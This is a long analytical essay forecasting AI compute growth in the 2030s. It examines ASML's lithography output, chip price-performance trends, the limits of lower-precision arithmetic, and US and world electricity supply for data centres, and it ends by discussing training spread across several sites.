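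In March, Patel described ASML as unusually restrained because it had never raised prices by more than its machines improved. By July, its executives were signalling that they had room to charge more, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company planned increases despite resistance from TSMC. Higher prices will raise output only if ASML and its suppliers spend the extra income on expansion. They cannot shorten an optics specialist's training by much, but they could pay for many more trainees to start in 2027, in time for the 2030s.

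TSMC could also spend much more. Todd notes that its capital expenditure over the past five years totalled only $150 billion. That averages $30 billion a year, about 3% of what companies now spend annually on AI chips and data centres.

The commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* expected chipmakers to correct their underbuilding and growth to stay exponential. That prediction therefore seems partly right. A factory that TSMC starts in late 2026 can open in 2028 or 2029, so it still has time to avoid another shortage of clean rooms. Nesov replied that EUV machines limit production more than TSMC's factories do. ASML's expansion suggests that this constraint can loosen too, but so far only enough for the fleet to grow by about a quarter each year. Growth could stay exponential at that rate, but it would be much slower than it has been recently.

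### New producers still need the same machines

Other companies could build leading-edge factories, but most would have to buy EUV machines from ASML. Elon Musk wants a factory that processes a million wafers a month, far more than any existing one. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two, but could not quickly develop a manufacturing process, which depends on knowledge that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have built up over decades. If the factory used a 3-nanometre process with 20 EUV exposures per wafer, it would need about 400 EUV machines, which ASML would take almost four years to make at the rate it plans for 2028.

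Intel is a more immediate alternative to TSMC. It has begun using ASML's newest EUV machines, High NA, to print some layers of a mass-produced laptop processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). More production at Intel or Samsung would ease the shortage of clean rooms and reduce dependence on TSMC, but it would still require EUV machines from ASML.

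Chipmakers could avoid EUV by returning to older processes such as 7-nanometre, which can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML makes about 130 of the most advanced DUV machines a year and plans the same two 30% increases. Patel thinks chipmakers might return to older processes if demand becomes extreme, but not on a large scale. Older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so large AI models have to move more data between chips, which is far slower than moving it within one.

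Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone understates how much performance would be lost by making them on older production lines. Patel gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the previous generation, Hopper. Blackwell does arithmetic two or three times as fast, but can run some large models about 20 times as fast, mainly because of better connections between chips. Designers could bring some, but not all, of these improvements to 7-nanometre chips.

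### Chinese production and other kinds of lithography

China has the strongest reason to build an independent supply chain. Its 7- and 14-nanometre factories still rely on DUV machines from ASML. Patel expects China to be making DUV machines entirely from domestic parts by 2030, perhaps around 100 a year, though Patel calls that number a wild guess. Patel also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to make them in large numbers.

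ASML needed five to seven years to get from working EUV machines to mass production. If China has working machines in 2030 and takes as long, it will reach mass production between 2035 and 2037. It might move faster, since it knows the method can work and is willing to spend heavily. But Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at only about 5%, measured in H100-equivalents. Even if that compute tripled while everyone else's stayed the same, the world total would rise by only about 10%. China could therefore matter a great deal to chip production in the late 2030s, but it is unlikely to make up for a slowdown in 2030.

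A different technology could remove the dependence on ASML. Several companies want to use particle accelerators to produce EUV light or X-rays for printing chips. Thompson's *ASML* lists a 2025 interview with James Proud, whose start-up Substrate is working on X-ray lithography and hopes to challenge TSMC. Patel thinks it very unlikely that anything simple and easy to mass-produce will arrive by 2030. Even a company that had a working machine today would not reach large volumes until 2031–2033 if it took as long as ASML did, and chipmakers would still have to adapt their manufacturing processes to the new machine.

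## Will a dollar keep buying more computing power through the 2030s?

Compute can keep growing even if companies stop raising their budgets, because each generation of chips does more computing for the same money. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov assumed, a constant yearly budget buys 29 times as much computing after ten years. At 1.2-fold, it buys only six times as much. Since spending will probably grow slowly after 2030, the taper objection depends more on this rate than on any other number.

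### The trend since 2023

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, shows that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The 90% confidence interval is 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold. Epoch AI divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, then fits an exponential curve to the 12 quarters up to the end of 2025.

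The 12 quarters include only one big improvement. Price-performance grew just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the Hopper generation. The result also depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain in two and three-quarter years, or 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI counts only the price of the chips, not the servers, buildings and power equipment around them.

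### What whole systems cost

Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of the rest goes on equipment that improves slowly. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by Bernstein analysts that mechanical and electrical systems account for almost a third of construction spending, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers.

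The cost of this equipment per operation still falls, because a data centre needs less of it for the same amount of computing as chips do more computing per watt. Suppose servers make up 60% of the cost and their computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, while computing per dollar for the other 40% grows in line with computing per watt, which rises 1.24-fold a year in Dean's forecast. Computing per dollar for the whole data centre then grows by an average of about 1.31-fold a year over a decade.

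The step from Hopper to Blackwell was smaller than that. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Blackwell system costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per chip as an H100 system, including networking and storage. By Nesov's figures, each Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing. That is a 1.23-fold gain per year over the two years between the systems. Nesov calculated 1.42-fold per year using an H100 cost of about $45,000 per chip, compared with roughly $31,000 in SemiAnalysis's figures. Nesov's cost included land and buildings, and H100 prices had also fallen.

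The newest generation, Rubin, is faster but much more expensive. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, put the full cost of owning and running one Rubin chip at $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for the GB300, the latest Blackwell version, and $1.84 for the earlier GB200. A Rubin chip therefore costs about 1.5 times as much as a GB300. The table divides the performance gains listed in *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) by that ratio.

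| Rubin compared with GB300 | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Nvidia's lowest figure | 1.6-fold | 1.06-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.74-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Arithmetic, Nvidia's highest figure | 5-fold | 3.3-fold |

Early tests of text generation fall in the middle of this range. The cloud company CoreWeave ran an older model, DeepSeek R1, on a pre-production Rubin system. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that a dollar generated about 1.5 times as much text as on a GB200 at ordinary speeds, and three times as much at high speeds. Over roughly two years, those gains amount to 1.2- to 1.7-fold a year. Rubin's advantage reaches eightfold against a GB200 running its 2025 software, so comparisons with old results can overstate the gains from new chips by including those from better software.

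### Memory prices in 2026

Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and it became scarcer in 2026. How much higher memory prices add to the cost of a data centre depends on how Nvidia sets its own prices. Bernstein estimates that memory makers receive 3–4% of the cost of a data centre. If memory prices tripled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, a data centre would cost 6–8% more. If Nvidia kept its gross margin of about 75%, it would charge four dollars for every extra dollar it paid, and the data centre would cost 24–32% more.

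Nvidia seems to be passing on higher costs. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for the financial year starting in early 2027. Memory is probably one of the main causes, though Rubin is also a more complicated system. Even a 30% price increase would cancel less than one year of progress if computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, and the increase should partly reverse when new memory factories open.

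A more lasting problem is that memory improves much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025. 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 41% a year per dollar, before adjusting for inflation, while memory capacity rose 9% and memory bandwidth 8%. As arithmetic gets cheaper, memory makes up more of a system's cost, and a trend based only on arithmetic increasingly overstates what buyers gain.

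### Where the gains come from

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* divided the improvement in chips into two parts. Each year, manufacturers fit about 1.25 times as many transistors into the same area, and Nvidia's designs get about 1.1 times as much computing from each transistor. Together these increase computing per unit of area roughly 1.35-fold a year. Price-performance also depends on what each unit of area costs, including the seller's profit.

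| Source of improvement | Past contribution | Outlook for the 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | about 1.25-fold a year | continues, but more slowly |
| Better chip design | about 1.1-fold a year | probably continues |
| Circuits specialised for AI, with 16-bit arithmetic | about tenfold in total | already used up |
| Arithmetic below 16 bits | about fourfold in total | at most two more steps |
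| Advanced packaging | hard to separate | continues for some time |
| Cheaper non-chip equipment | hard to separate | continues slowly |
| Lower profit margins | none yet at Nvidia | 1.3- to 2.5-fold, once |

The specialised circuits explain much of the long-run trend. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and "tensor cores", which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the two changes raised speed roughly tenfold. Performance per dollar grew 41% a year, or about 470-fold over 18 years. Without the tenfold gain, it would have grown about 47-fold, or 24% a year.

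Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a more optimistic figure. It found that AI chips' performance per dollar, measured in 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 1.39-fold a year. The uncertainty is large, from about 1.27-fold to 1.54-fold a year, and the data end in 2023.

Packaging helps by joining several dies into a processor larger than any single die a lithography machine can print. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect. Nesov suggested that packaging may now be what sustains the trend, by making the parts of a data centre outside the chips cheaper per transistor. Those parts might keep getting cheaper even if the chips don't.

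### Why lower precision must run out

Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits (binary digits). A 16-bit format can represent about 65,000 values, an 8-bit format 256, and a 4-bit format only 16. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, so designers have moved AI work to shorter formats, which need smaller circuits and less data traffic. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed.

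The fastest number format on Nvidia's chips went from 16 bits in 2016 to 4 bits in 2024. Those two halvings made chips about four times as fast, a gain of 1.19-fold a year on top of other improvements. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1 bit, which can represent just two values. Even if models worked well with 1-bit arithmetic, chips would gain at most another factor of four, equal to about four years of progress at 1.4-fold a year.

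In practice the gain may be smaller. Nvidia's 4-bit format already needs a separate scale factor for every 16 numbers to stay accurate enough. Rubin can store each model parameter as a 3-bit code that points to one of eight values in a table. But Ibarra and colleagues explain that the chip then multiplies those values in 8-bit arithmetic, so the shorter code saves memory without speeding up the arithmetic.

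Differences in numerical precision also distort some well-known claims about progress. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips improved a thousandfold between 2016 and 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the new one. It also counts a feature that doubles speed by skipping zeros. Without these two effects, the gain is 125-fold, or 1.83-fold a year instead of about 2.4-fold, before accounting for the newer chips' higher price.

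Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so doubling speed by halving precision doesn't raise a chip's measured performance. The GB300 is an exception because it runs 4-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as 8-bit. Epoch AI rates it at roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's 2016 chip, which matches its 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, it would be about 120 times. Using the 8-bit figure would lower the growth between the first and last quarters from 1.4-fold to about 1.3-fold a year.

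### What lower profit margins would add

If buyers stopped paying the 60% that Nesov counted as avoidable profit, a dollar would buy 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much computing. This increase is the one-time gain of almost three years in Nesov's reply to the commenter.

The 60% figure is an extreme case, based on profit making up 90% of the price of an H100 server. Nesov later cited an estimate that about $22 billion of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt goes to Nvidia. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, which would make its share of the profit about $16 billion, or a third of the total cost. Removing all of that margin would make computing 1.5 times cheaper, equivalent to 1.2 years of progress. Nesov put the margin at about a quarter of the total cost, and removing that would be equivalent to less than a year of progress.

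Nvidia's margin is no lower than the 73.4% of a year earlier, so a lower margin could still give buyers more computing per dollar in the 2030s. Google has already obtained much of this gain by designing its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, although the comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners and leaves out its own design costs.

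Owners could also save money by keeping equipment longer. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $7 billion if its computing equipment lasts seven years. Slower progress in chips would make this more attractive, because old chips would stay competitive for longer. But the saving of about 18% would also come only once.

### Would flat spending slow the research too?

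The strongest argument against relying on price-performance is that it also depends on spending. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* expected that keeping up the gains in chip efficiency would take exponentially growing research budgets. Chip sales fund those budgets, so if sales level off, research does too, and the commenter thought the gains might then drop almost to zero. If so, flat spending would end both the growth in purchases and most of the improvement in what each dollar buys, and compute growth would slow for both reasons.

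Nesov agreed that progress might slow but treated the long-run trend as a reasonable starting point. People have always found it hard to predict which invention would sustain Moore's law next, yet price-performance kept improving. Nesov added that semiconductor research takes many years to pay off, so the AI boom of the 2020s may still produce gains in the 2030s. However, research budgets grew for most of the period the trend covers, so the trend is weak evidence about what would happen if budgets stopped growing.

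*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. There were about 20 doublings in that time, so each took around 15% more researchers than the one before.

This supports the commenter's concern but suggests a milder slowdown. If the number of researchers stayed constant, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. At today's growth of 1.25-fold a year, density doubles in 3.1 years. The next three doublings would take 3.1, 3.6 and 4.1 years, so density would grow by an average of about 1.21-fold a year over almost 11 years. The calculation assumes that the historical pattern continues, and progress could slow more abruptly if the remaining problems are unusually hard.

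Nvidia could keep increasing its research spending even if its sales stayed flat. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% over the year to $9.2 billion a quarter, but that was only 8% of revenue. If it halved its prices without selling more chips, its revenue after production costs would still be about three times those expenses. Research into denser transistors is more vulnerable to flat sales, because chip manufacturers and their equipment suppliers do most of it and have thinner margins. Phone makers' orders used to fund much of that work, but those orders are now shrinking.

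### Roadmaps and physical limits

Manufacturers plan to keep making denser chips well into the 2030s. The Belgian research centre imec's roadmap includes new manufacturing processes up to 2036. It relies increasingly on stacking transistors on top of each other, because the finest wires hardly get any closer together after about 2030. Each layer takes extra manufacturing steps, so the cost per transistor falls more slowly than the density rises. Feynman, Nvidia's generation after Rubin, will also use stacked chips.

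The commenter who split the trend expected transistor density to grow 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year until 2045, helped by ASML's newest lithography machines and their planned successors. TSMC's plans imply slower growth of about 1.06-fold a year from 2025 to 2028. In 2025 it announced that its 1.4-nanometre process, due in 2028, would fit about 20% more transistors into the same area than the 2-nanometre process it was introducing that year.

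Physical limits on energy use are further away. Nvidia's B300 chip, the processor in GB300 systems, performs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second at a rated power of 1,100 watts, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, tens of millions of times less. Real chips can't get close to this limit because they also lose energy in their wires and through leakage.

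In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the practical efficiency limit for conventional chips is roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 370 times better than the B300. If computing per watt grows 1.24-fold a year, chips would take 27 years to reach that limit. Even with 1.5-fold annual growth, they would take almost 15 years, so energy limits alone are unlikely to stop progress before about 2040.

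### Three rates for the 2030s

The table combines these estimates into three possible rates for whole data centres. The fourth column covers the price of each unit of chip area, including profit margins. None of the cases includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic. A successful move to 2-bit arithmetic would at most double performance, adding about 7% a year over a decade.

| Case | Denser transistors | Chip design | Cheaper chip area | Price-performance a year | Gain in ten years |
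|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.00 | about 1.15-fold | 4-fold |
| Middle | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.04 | about 1.25-fold | 9-fold |
| High | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.06 | about 1.4-fold | 29-fold |

The low case assumes density grows at the pace TSMC has announced, chip design improves more slowly because research slows, and rising manufacturing costs cancel out any fall in margins. In the middle case, density grows at the bottom of the commenter's range, design keeps improving at its current pace, and Nvidia's present margin disappears over ten years. The high case uses the top of that range and adds a 2% annual fall in manufacturing costs.

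The middle rate is the most plausible because it is close to both the 1.23-fold yearly gain from Hopper to Blackwell, based on SemiAnalysis's costs, and the 1.24-fold long-run trend without the specialised circuits. The high case is possible, but it requires transistors to improve faster than TSMC's plans suggest.

If computing power per dollar grew 1.25-fold a year, that would still support a gradual taper, though with slower compute growth than Nesov and the commenter expected. With spending rising 10% a year, compute would grow about 1.38-fold annually instead of 1.55-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take almost 22 years instead of 16.

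## Can electricity supply keep up with data centres in the 2030s?

If ASML carries out its plans and half of its machines are used to make AI chips, factories will make more than 100 gigawatts' worth of them in 2030, and more each year after that. Data centres will need enough electricity to run these chips. Gigawatts (GW) measure power at a given moment, while energy agencies usually report a year's consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh). A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

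### How much electricity AI uses

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Ordinary computing accounted for most of this use, which was 1.7% of the world total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency forecasts that electricity use will triple at AI data centres by 2030 and rise 40% at conventional ones (Kauf, *Key questions on energy and AI*, 2026). Combined with the 950 TWh total it expects in 2030, these growth rates imply that AI data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025 and would use about 510 TWh in 2030.

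The table compares this with other projections. It assumes that the AI data centres in the Europe 2031 forecast run at 80% of their capacity on average.

| Projection | Covers | TWh a year | Average GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | AI data centres | 170 | 19 |
| IEA, 2030 | AI data centres | 510 | 58 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | AI data centres | 400–670 | 46–77 |
| Europe 2031, 2031 | AI data centres | 2,600 | 300 |
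| IEA, 2030 | All data centres | 950–1,000 | 108–114 |
| IEA's highest case, 2035 | All data centres | about 1,700 | about 195 |

The upper IEA figure for 2030 comes from its November outlook, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The 2035 figure comes from the IEA's 2025 report, which projected that data centres would use up to 4.4% of the world's electricity by that year, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Epoch AI expected AI to use 1.2% of world electricity in 2030 but thought the share could easily exceed 2%. The table applies those shares to the 33,600 TWh of world demand forecast for 2030 in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

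Forecasters who start from chip production therefore expect AI's power use to be several times as high as energy forecasters predict. Part of the gap comes from assumptions about investment. The IEA expects about $4 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). That averages $800 billion a year over five years, less than the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies were already spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

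The IEA correctly forecast the 17% growth in data centres' total electricity use in 2025. But use at AI data centres grew 50% that year, and at that rate it would reach almost 1,300 TWh in 2030. The IEA's 2030 forecast for these centres looks low unless spending stops growing or shortages get worse. The agency does expect shortages of chips and energy equipment to slow growth until 2030, and thinks growth could be stronger afterwards.

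### What 4% and 40% of US electricity would mean

Todd's article for 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 if chip sales stay at their current level. Another tenfold increase would bring this to 40% or more. Todd compares the estimate with US generating capacity of about 1,230 GW, of which 4% is about 50 GW and 40% is about 490 GW.

However, power plants don't run at full capacity all year. US plants generate about 500 GW on average, because solar panels produce nothing at night and many gas plants run only when demand is high. AI data centres run most of the time. If they average 80% of capacity, 50 GW of them would use about 8% of the electricity the country generates, and 490 GW would use almost 80%. The tenfold increase is therefore about twice as hard to supply as its 40% share of capacity implies.

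Other estimates for 2028 vary widely. Todd cites a projection by the research organisation RAND that AI will need 117 GW, or 8.4% of US capacity, and estimates of 3.5–5% from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and SemiAnalysis. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds, projected in December 2024 that all US data centres would use 325–580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7–12% of the country's electricity, up from 4.4% in 2023.

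### Ways to add supply

The table gives approximate US costs for supplying one gigawatt of data centres, which themselves cost about $50 billion.

| Source of supply | Rough cost | Time needed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grid connection | depends on distance | 4–6 years with a new line or substation | transformers, permits |
| Spare grid capacity | cost of batteries or backup generators | 1–3 years | grid rules, location |
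| Gas plant on site | $3–4 billion | 2–4 years once turbines are available | turbines, gas pipelines |
| Solar with batteries | $8 billion | 2–3 years | land, winter output |
| Restarted nuclear plant | $2 billion | 3–4 years | very few suitable reactors |
| New nuclear plant | $16 billion | 10 years or more | experienced builders |

Most developers prefer to connect to the grid. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026). In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the local system supplies at its peak. The queues for grid connections overstate real demand, however, because many of these data centres will never be built and developers often ask for larger connections than they need at first.

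Using spare capacity is the fastest way to get more power from the grid. Grid operators build enough plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand peaks, which leaves much of that capacity unused the rest of the time. A data centre can connect without new power plants if it agrees to draw less from the grid during those hours, by delaying some work or running on its own batteries and generators. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that US grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption in this way, equal to about 22 hours at full power.

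AI data centres will need batteries anyway, because their power draw can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. But the spare capacity is spread unevenly across the country, and once data centres have used it, further growth requires new power plants.

Gas plants can supply power at any hour, but turbines are scarce. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, make most of the large ones. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the manufacturers are expanding. GE Vernova said in late 2025 that it would raise its output to about 24 GW a year by 2028, but utilities around the world also want those turbines.

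Some US developers are building gas plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for the grid. Kauf puts the planned projects at 47 GW. Satellite images show that about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, so developers must build 30–70% more capacity than they use. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, but doubts that building it will be faster than waiting for a grid connection for large numbers of data centres while turbines are in short supply. Smaller engines and fuel cells are made in other factories, so they can relieve some of the shortage.

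Solar power with batteries avoids turbines. Panels in a sunny region produce about a quarter of their rated output on average. Supplying 1 GW around the clock therefore takes about 4.5 GW of panels, allowing for losses, and batteries that can deliver 1 GW for 16 hours. At $1,100 per kilowatt of panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour of storage, this costs about $8 billion. If investors want a 10% return over 20 years, the electricity costs about $110 per megawatt-hour, compared with roughly $80 for industrial users today. The panels would cover around 100 square kilometres, and the site would still need gas generators or the grid during long cloudy periods.

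Nuclear power can add little before the mid-2030s. There are plans to restart three closed US reactors: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Together they would supply a little over 2 GW. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and opened seven years late. Technology companies have signed agreements for small modular reactors, which would be partly built in factories, but no US company has yet built them in quantity.

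By 2030, on-site gas, restarted reactors and the spare capacity in the Duke estimate could together support about 90–105 GW of new US data centres. That is roughly double the 50 GW that Todd's 4% implies, but less than RAND's projection for 2028. This estimate assumes that developers of nearly all new data centres accept occasional power cuts and build where the grid has room. Solar could add to this by 2030 if developers order it soon. New reactors, long transmission lines and most of the turbines from expanded factories will not help much before the early or mid-2030s.

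### How fast electricity systems have grown before

Todd notes that countries have expanded their electricity systems on this scale before. US generation rose from about 330 TWh in 1950 to 1,530 TWh in 1970, or 7.9% a year. At today's size, that rate would add about 40 GW of average output in the first year. If all the added output went to AI, AI's power supply would take about seven years to grow tenfold from 50 GW, so AI could reach Todd's 40% around 2035 rather than 2030.

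Chip production would not allow it much sooner. The 490 GW of AI data centres would be more than Europe 2031 forecasts for the whole world in 2031.

China's electricity demand grew 5.2% in 2025 and should grow 5.5% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), while US growth is close to 2%. China uses more than 10,000 TWh a year, so 5.5% growth adds over 60 GW of average demand in a year.

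The next table converts these growth rates into AI capacity. It assumes that AI gets half of the added electricity and that AI data centres run at 80% of capacity. The world figure, which includes the US and China, uses the forecast growth of 1,100 TWh a year reported by Down To Earth.

| Electricity system | Average power added each year | AI capacity this could support each year |
|---|---|---|
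| United States, present growth | 10 GW | 6 GW |
| United States, postwar growth rate | 40 GW | 25 GW |
| China, present growth | 63 GW | 39 GW |
| World, IEA forecast to 2030 | 126 GW | 79 GW |

Most of the growth in electricity consumption is happening outside the countries that now lead in AI. Emerging economies will account for nearly 80% of it through 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. That leaves only about 25 GW of additional average power a year for all advanced economies combined, and this must also cover electric cars, heating and industry.

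The postwar comparison also has limits. Cheap fossil fuels and steadily larger power plants helped utilities grow then, and rising demand came from millions of homes and factories, whereas AI data centres concentrate demand at a few sites. But data centres would need less new distribution wiring than a comparable expansion of household use, and solar panels and batteries are much quicker to install than the power plants of the 1950s.

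### Paying two or three times the usual price

Some people think electricity is an inconvenience rather than a hard limit, because it is only a small part of AI's cost. Todd argues that AI companies could pay two or three times as much for power if a lack of it were holding back trillions of dollars of revenue.

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that, or $5.1 billion. Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour costs $0.7 billion if the site runs at full power all year. Assuming the $8.5 billion includes electricity at about the usual price, this leaves $2.7 billion for buildings, networking, cooling, staff and everything else.

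| Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity, per year | Total cost, per year | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0.7 billion | $8.5 billion | none |
| $160 | $1.4 billion | $9.2 billion | 8% |
| $240 | $2.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 16% |

If price-performance improves 1.25-fold a year, tripling the electricity price would cancel only about eight months of progress. Almost every option above costs less than that tripled price. A new nuclear plant as expensive as Vogtle would have to sell electricity at around $230 per megawatt-hour to earn its owners a 10% return over 40 years.

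A year's delay costs a data centre's owner far more than a year of expensive power. A finished data centre that stands idle for a year saves $0.7 billion on electricity but wastes most of the $7.8 billion in other costs for that year. Paying triple the usual price for electricity would add $7 billion over five years. An owner whose chips are ready should therefore accept almost any power source that gets the data centre running a year sooner, which explains why developers buy small gas generators that no utility would choose for ordinary customers.

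This argument shows that high electricity prices alone are unlikely to stop AI growth, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly suppliers can respond. Higher prices can lead a turbine maker to open a new production line or a factory owner to sell their grid connection, but the production line takes time to open and the connection can be sold only once.

### Permits, workers and neighbours

A developer can pay extra for a place in the turbine queue, but money is less effective at speeding up a transmission line that needs approval from hundreds of landowners and several local governments. Epoch AI found that the largest US power plants had taken two to six years to build. It estimated two to three years for a new one for AI because it expected strong demand to overcome some of the usual obstacles. That estimate is plausible for a gas plant with its turbines already on order, but optimistic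 for a site that also needs a pipeline or a new transmission line.

Skilled labour may be harder to expand. Data centres, power plants, transmission lines and chip factories all need electricians, welders and engineers, often at the same time. Higher wages attract workers from other projects immediately, but training new ones takes years. Steady construction would ease the shortage by the mid-2030s, but a sudden fall in AI investment could drive many trainees into other work.

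Local opposition could grow along with the industry. US developers are building 21 large AI data centres, all but two within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. People living nearby worry about pollution, noise and electricity bills.

Data centres don't always raise those bills. Where the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can help pay the grid's fixed costs, and regulators can make data centres pay for the upgrades they need. But if AI companies bid two or three times the usual price for scarce power, other customers may have to pay more too, which could lead politicians to restrict data centres.

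Developers can partly avoid local limits by building elsewhere. Texas approves large projects more readily than many other states, and Gulf countries have gas, sunlight and money. Companies can also divide work among several smaller sites, although this makes training a single model more complicated. Moving doesn't end the shortage of turbines and transformers, because manufacturers sell them on a world market.

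### Will power or chips run short first?

The chip plans imply a fairly steady demand for new power. If ASML makes 110 EUV machines a year after 2028, half of all EUV capacity goes to AI, and chips last five years, AI will need close to 80 GW of new power a year from 2031 to 2035. This figure is new production minus retirements, because new chips can use the electricity supply of the ones they replace. It is similar to the 73 GW that Europe 2031 projects AI will add in 2031.

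80 GW of new data centres running at 80% of capacity would need about half of the growth in electricity now forecast for the entire world. If other users kept their share, world electricity demand would have to grow about 4.7% a year in the early 2030s, instead of about 3.3%. That seems achievable with several years' notice, since China's electricity system, which is much larger than average, already grows faster. Worldwide, chips are therefore more likely than electricity to limit AI compute growth in the early 2030s.

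Keeping up would be much harder for the United States. If half of the new AI capacity went there, it would increase national electricity use by almost 6% a year. With growth from other users, total growth would approach the postwar rate. Some chips would probably have to wait for power, go to other countries or run beside their own gas plants. Power could easily be the tighter limit in the United States until at least the mid-2030s, even though it is not worldwide.

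If chip production grew faster, with ASML's output rising 20% a year after 2028, electricity would probably become the main limit by 2035. AI would add about 200 GW of data centres that year, which would need more new electricity than the whole world now adds for every purpose. Power suppliers would have to double their rate of expansion within a few years.

The outlook for electricity supply therefore fits a gradual slowdown better than exponential growth at a constant rate. Adding 80 GW in 2035 to about 700 GW of existing AI data centres would increase their power capacity by 11%. If computing per watt still improved 1.24-fold a year, AI compute would grow about 1.4-fold that year. AI would by then use about one-seventh of the world's electricity, roughly three times the share the IEA projects for all data centres in its highest case.

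## Does training across many sites get around power limits?

A country can have enough electricity for AI but no single site that can power the largest training runs. Nesov expects the largest model of 2031 to need 10 gigawatts of chips for pretraining, which is more than the capacity of any US power plant. Supporters of the taper objection answer that companies can divide one training run among several smaller sites. Some already do. How well this works depends mainly on how much data the sites must exchange.

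### Why training has usually stayed in one place

To train a model on thousands of chips, developers divide the chips into groups and give each group a copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy. Engineers call this cycle a step. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

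Chips within a group also exchange intermediate results many times during each step, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. These exchanges need the fastest links and the shortest cables. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data centre that has two storeys to keep the cables short and gives each chip an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the others. A company that spreads a training run over several sites therefore usually keeps at least one whole copy of the model at each site and sends only gradients over long distances.

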